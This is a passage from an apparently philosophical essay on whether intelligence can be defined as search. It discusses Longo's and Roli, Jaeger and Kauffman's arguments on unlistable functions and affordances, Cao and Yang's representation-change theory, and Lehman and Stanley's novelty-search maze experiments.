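2. In evolution, the variables that matter are functions, such as hearing or floating, because selection acts on what an organism's parts do for the whole.
3. Each part has an indefinite number of possible functions, and they have no order that would let a rule run through them.
4. So nobody can state the space of biological functions in advance, and the space changes whenever a new function appears.
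5. Nobody can state the niches in advance either, because a new organ can itself become a place for something else to live.
6. So no law like those of physics determines the course of evolution.

Longo and colleagues' main example is the swim bladder, a sac of gas that lets a fish hover in the water. They say it began as a lung that had taken in some water, and that nothing about the lungs of earlier fish marked floating as one of their functions. Once swim bladders existed, a worm or bacterium could evolve to live only inside them. They argue that nobody could name all the new uses for existing body parts that humans might evolve over the next three million years, because nobody could list all the environments humans might face, or know that the list was complete.

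Premise 3 has to mean that no short description covers the whole set of functions, not simply that there are too many possibilities. Longo and colleagues also point out that the universe could not produce every protein of 200 amino acids even in 10^39 times its lifetime. There are about 10^260 of these proteins, but "all chains of 200 links of 20 kinds" describes the whole set in a few words, just as "all six-digit codes" describes the lock's.

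Physicists can work with infinite spaces without trouble, Longo and colleagues explain, because ordinary space is the same everywhere and in every direction, so three axes are enough to define all of it. They see no comparable regularity among functions. The bones of the human middle ear descend from jawbones, for example, but no general rule leads from chewing to hearing. This makes premise 3 plausible but doesn't prove it, since people may not have found the right way to describe functions.

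### The engine block and the coconut

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, extend the argument to individual organisms and to machines. They use the psychologist James Gibson's concept of an affordance, something an environment offers a creature, for good or ill. A screwdriver can drive screws, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. An engine block can drive a car, form the chassis of a tractor, hold down papers, store wine bottles in its cylinders or crack coconuts with a corner.

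From such examples, they argue in four steps:

1. Nobody can list all the uses of an object, because they depend on the goals, abilities and surroundings of whoever uses it, and these keep changing.
2. One cannot deduce one use from another. Knowing that an engine block makes a good paperweight does not tell anyone that it can open a coconut.
3. An algorithm works by deduction from a fixed ontology, the stock of objects, properties and rules that its designers gave it. It can therefore find only uses that this ontology already implies.
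4. Organisms find uses that no fixed ontology implies, so they can do something that no algorithm can.

They conclude that artificial general intelligence is impossible as long as it runs on algorithms. A planning program could find the coconut trick, they say, if its programmer specified that the block has hard, sharp corners, that hitting breakable things against such corners breaks them, and that coconuts are breakable, but then the programmer would have made the discovery.

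Step 2 is true but irrelevant, because a use can follow from an object's shape, weight and hardness rather than from another use. A program that simulates solid objects, with no information about their uses, could drop a virtual coconut on a virtual engine block and record the result. Roli and colleagues would probably answer that the use was already implicit in the simulator's rules. But then anything a program discovers would be implicit in its rules, so no discovery could count against step 3. If coconuts and brains obey physical laws, one could also say that people's discoveries are implicit in those laws.

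Finding the next possibility does not require a complete list. Roli and colleagues compare their conclusion to Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that no program can list all the truths of arithmetic without including falsehoods. Programs can still prove new theorems despite this limit. Similarly, *CreativityBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can repurpose tools, includes instructions to name six uses for one part of an object, one normal and five for emergencies. This can be done without listing every possible use.

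Roli and colleagues concede that one can always extend a formal model to cover a behaviour it left out, but object that this process never ends. The objection also applies to organisms, since no organism ever finishes discovering the uses of a screwdriver.

### Spaces that rules generate

A defender of the search definition can agree that nobody can list the possibilities in advance but reply that a search doesn't need a list. Newell and Simon required only a test for solutions and a generator of candidates. For example, a simple rule can generate every string of letters and spaces in order of length, which includes every English sentence. "Crack the coconut on the engine block" has 37 characters, and there are about 10^53 strings of that length. The rule would eventually generate this sentence, along with a description of every use of an engine block that anyone will ever think of. Another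 rule can generate all computer programs.

The same reply works for evolution if the candidates are genotypes. The DNA sequence of the first fish with a swim bladder was one of the possible sequences long before there were fish. But nobody could have said then how well it would do, because that depended on the other organisms around it, including some that did not yet exist. The argument of Longo and colleagues is therefore a stronger objection to an objective function stated in advance than to a possibility space stated in advance. The difficulty is greater than that of a moving fitness peak. When an animal's best length changes, for example, we at least know in advance that length matters.

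Longo and colleagues can object that a list of sequences is not a list of functions. They suggest that describing a new niche may take new words with new meanings, and a machine that prints strings of letters does not understand any of them. They are right that such a list explains very little, because including every possibility does not show where to find the good ones. Nearly all the work is in generating good candidates early.

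*Large Discovery Models* (2026) describes a search that builds up its space of hypotheses as it goes, because a scientist's possible hypotheses may be impossible to list in advance. A generative model proposes hypotheses, and a statistical model helps to decide which to test. On this account, discovery involves changing which hypotheses the search can express or reach, as well as testing untried designs.

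### Changing the representation

Sometimes a problem is hard because it is in the wrong form, as with the dominoes on the chessboard before the solver thinks about the colours of the squares. Newell and Simon suggested that the solver searches among representations. If so, changing the search space is itself a search, at a higher level.

Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, develop this idea into a general theory. R is a system's current stock of concepts, tools and hypotheses, G is the condition it is trying to reach, and D measures how far apart they are. Intelligence, on this theory, consists of changing R step by step so as to minimise

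the sum of D_t(R_t, G_t) over all steps t

Applying a known concept and inventing a new one both change R, so a single formula covers both. But the subscripts on D and G mean that the measure and the target may also change at every step. Without some restriction on how they change, the formula fits any behaviour. Someone who wanders from topic to topic and solves nothing can count as perfectly intelligent if the target at each step is whatever they have just arrived at. Cao and Yang call the formula schematic, and as a definition of intelligence it would be impossible to refute.

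They also give two conditions that someone could test. A new concept is useful for a family of problems if it pays for itself and if it brings some previously unsolvable problems within reach of the same search effort. Paying for itself means that

length of the concept's definition + length of all solutions with it < length of all solutions without it

Suppose a concept takes 20 symbols to define and shortens each solution from 30 symbols to 10. It saves nothing on one problem, since 20 + 10 is 30, but on four problems it cuts the total from 120 symbols to 60. Colouring the chessboard easily saves more than its definition adds, because the same short argument works for every larger board with an even number of squares per side, while the number of arrangements to try grows with the board.

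The two conditions need a small correction. Cao and Yang assign infinite length to a problem that a searcher cannot solve with the effort available. If any problem was unsolvable before, the total on the right is infinite, and the first condition holds for any concept, however long, that makes every problem solvable. If any problem remains unsolvable, both totals are infinite and the condition fails, however useful the concept is for the rest. Comparing lengths only for problems that were solvable both before and after would fix this.

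With that repair, a higher-level search can explain something. DreamCoder, a program that Cao and Yang describe, solves programming tasks and saves fragments that recur in its solutions to a library for use on later tasks. The candidates are code fragments, and one can check whether adding them makes later tasks easier. For a person who suddenly notices the colours of the squares, nobody has specified the candidates or the order in which the mind considers them. Until someone does, saying that the person searched among representations only restates that they found a good one.

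Defining intelligence as search also risks an infinite regress, because a search among representations needs its own set of candidates and its own way of scoring them. Letting the highest-level search cover all programs can stop the regress, since any concept a computer can use is part of some program. The search's success then depends on which programs it tries first, and by the no-free-lunch theorem no order is best for every problem. Intelligence can still be defined as search, but most of the explanation for adaptability and foresight has to come from whatever sets the order, such as evolution, education or training data.

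Researchers dispute how far current AI systems can change their own representations. Cao and Yang rank systems on four levels. They put DreamCoder on the third level and AlphaEvolve on the second, because people supply AlphaEvolve's language and test. They find no clear example of the fourth level, where a system invents lasting concepts and revises its own standards for judging them. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues reach a similar view in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), using the philosopher Margaret Boden's three kinds of creativity: combining familiar ideas, exploring an existing conceptual space, and creating a new one. They argue that AI achievements so far, including new theorems, fall mostly into the first two kinds.

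These classifications depend on how one describes the space. A proof that introduces a new concept leaves the space of proofs that use the old concepts but stays within the space of all proofs. Genewein and colleagues imagine training a modern language model on as much text as such models use now, but containing only the science known before Newton, to see whether it could work its way to general relativity. They think it highly improbable that it would. Either result would be informative because it would not depend on how anyone defines a new space.

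### Where the goal comes from

The objective function raises the same question as the search space. Roli and colleagues argue that an algorithm cannot want anything, so nothing is relevant or irrelevant to it. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that living things differ from algorithms because they make and maintain themselves, which allows them to set their own goals. Roli and colleagues also argue that a program's actions do not come from the history of its internal organisation. A forum post, *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world*, replies that a language model's weights are such a history.

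Organisms, like chess programs, have goals they did not choose. A squirrel wants food because animals without that drive starved and left no offspring, and it can set itself smaller goals, such as reaching a certain branch, only because it already has that drive. The remaining difference is that a squirrel dies if it fails to get food, whereas a chess program that loses carries on as before.

A supplied goal can also be poor. *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026) points out that no search can recover a property that its evaluator doesn't measure, and that automation may only make it more efficient to pursue a badly framed question. An evaluator can mislead even when it measures exactly what people want.

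### The deceptive maze

Lehman and Stanley (2011) demonstrated this in *Abandoning Objectives* with simulated robots in a maze. Each robot had six sensors for the distance to the nearest wall and four that showed the direction of the exit. A small neural network steered each robot, and an evolutionary program produced the networks by mutation and selection, 250 at a time. A robot had a fixed time to reach the exit, and each run could test up to 250,000 robots.

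In one version, the program selected the robots that finished closest to the exit. In the other, called novelty search, it selected those that finished somewhere new. Novelty was a robot's average distance from its k nearest neighbours:

novelty(x) = (dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μ_k)) ÷ k

Here μ₁ to μ_k are the nearest finishing points of other robots, both in the current population and in an archive of earlier robots that were novel when they appeared. The maze experiments used squared distances, so a robot whose nearest neighbours all finished 2 units away scores 4, and one whose neighbours all finished 20 units away scores 400. The score does not depend on where the exit is. The program checked whether a robot had reached the exit only so that the search could stop.

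The mazes had dead ends that ran close to the exit, while the correct route first led away from it. Lehman and Stanley also tried selecting robots at random.

| Maze | Selecting for novelty | Selecting for closeness | Selecting at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs solved | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | – |

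Even in the medium maze, novelty search needed 18,274 tests on average, about a third of the 56,334 needed when selecting for closeness. In the hard maze, selecting for closeness was no better than selecting at random. The lock's display helped the hill climber because every correct digit brought it nearer to opening the lock, whereas getting nearer to the goal in the maze usually meant going further into a dead end. Novelty search doesn't keep returning to a dead end, because finishing there stops being novel once a few robots have done it.

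Removing two of the outer walls made the method ineffective. With the walls in place, a robot usually had to learn to steer round obstacles to finish somewhere new. Once they were gone, it could do so just by leaving the maze in a slightly different direction from the last robot, and there was no limit to the number of such directions.

The number of possible behaviours was not the cause. When Lehman and Stanley recorded each robot's position at 200 moments instead of only at the end, novelty search did about as well as before in the walled maze. It still worked, but took about three times as long, when they divided the maze into 16 squares and ignored differences within a square. It did much worse when they described each robot only by its distance from the exit, solving the maze in 11 of 40 runs. Robots in quite different places then counted as the same, so the program could discard the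 ones on the right route.

Later researchers found similar limits. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) reports that novelty search gets lost in unrestricted domains, and proposes combining it with human guidance and an ordinary objective. *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) adds a fitness score because novelty search can fail when the space of behaviours is vast or includes differences irrelevant to the task. Lehman and Stanley themselves warned against concluding that novelty search is better than pursuing an objective.

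### Whether novelty is another objective

*Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026) takes the view that novelty search does have an objective, namely novelty, and so replaces one objective with another. *Agent Spaces* (2021) adds that a person has to decide which differences in behaviour count, so the results depend on that person's beliefs. For example, someone who chooses to record where a robot finishes, and not how often it turns left, already assumes that location matters.

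Novelty fits the definition of an objective function as a rule that scores every candidate. It is unusual because each robot's score depends on the robots before it. The first robot to finish in a corner scores highly, while the hundredth scores almost nothing for the same behaviour. Optimisation power requires a fixed ranking, so it cannot measure progress over a whole run. One could instead score the whole collection of robots by how much of the maze their finishing points cover. That objective stays fixed, and in a walled maze a collection that covers every part of the floor must include a robot at the exit.

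The experiments are thus compatible with defining intelligence as search. They count against the narrower assumption that the way to reach a goal is to reward whatever looks closest to it. A goal can be used to recognise a solution even when rewarding closeness to it does not help to find one.

Some recent projects try to remove the objective more thoroughly. *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* describes a system with no score, whose designers expect novelty to arise as a by-product of blind variation and competition. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) evolves language models together with the tasks they have to solve. It filters out gibberish and impossible tasks, and calls these filters minimal criteria instead of objectives. In a search problem they would be constraints, but the system also selects among models and adjusts the difficulty of tasks, so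 it still favours some of what passes the filters over the rest. The paper reports a broader range of abilities than its researchers got from methods that optimise benchmark scores directly.

*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) repeats an older experiment called Picbreeder, in which visitors to a website bred pictures by picking the ones they liked. The new version replaces the visitors with AI models that can see images, and gives them no explicit objective. The models still have preferences, because they learned from human pictures and descriptions. The researchers ask whether simulating several personalities produces real variety or only a fixed set of favourites.

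They still regard building a credibly open-ended system as an unsolved problem. It is hard to say what would solve it, since *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) finds that earlier work had produced no rigorous definition of open-endedness. A 2024 proposal requires a system's products to be novel and learnable for an observer. This raises the same difficulty as Lenat and Feigenbaum's uninformed beholder, because a process might be open-ended for a child and predictable for an expert.

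### Options that no one had represented

Roli and colleagues imagine a robot that has to open a coconut and has only an engine block, which it has been using as a paperweight. Moving about at random, the robot might bump into the block and register that it is hard and sharp. It might also discover that it can push the block to the left. They conclude that the robot could not know which discovery would be useful unless a programmer had told it.

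But the robot may not need to know. If it happens to knock the coconut against the block, and can tell an open coconut from a closed one, it can repeat what worked without a concept of sharpness. The fish whose lungs took in water had no concept of floating. Experimenting in the world has an advantage here over experimenting in a model, because real objects have properties that a model leaves out. A robot whose model represents engine blocks only as weights could plan indefinitely without finding this way to open the coconut. Genewein and colleagues make the same point about assumptions built into AI systems. These assumptions make a search faster, but if they exclude the right hypothesis, the search will not find it even with more computing power.

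The task gets much harder when it takes several steps and only the last one produces a visible benefit. Roli and colleagues think the robot would then depend on blind luck. Novelty search offers a partial answer, since a robot that keeps track of every new effect it can produce may collect the necessary steps before it knows what they are for. But most real environments are more like the maze with missing walls, and a robot could go on arranging coconuts in new patterns indefinitely. It would need past experience or past selection to bias it towards effects that are likely to matter.

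This kind of adaptability is difficult to test. ARC-AGI-3 hides the rules and the aim of each game but supplies the set of actions, so a perfect score shows that a player can find out what the given actions do, but not whether it would think of an action that nobody had provided. To test that, an examiner would have to check the outcome, such as whether the coconut was open, because a list of correct answers would give no credit to an agent that found an unlisted use for the engine block.
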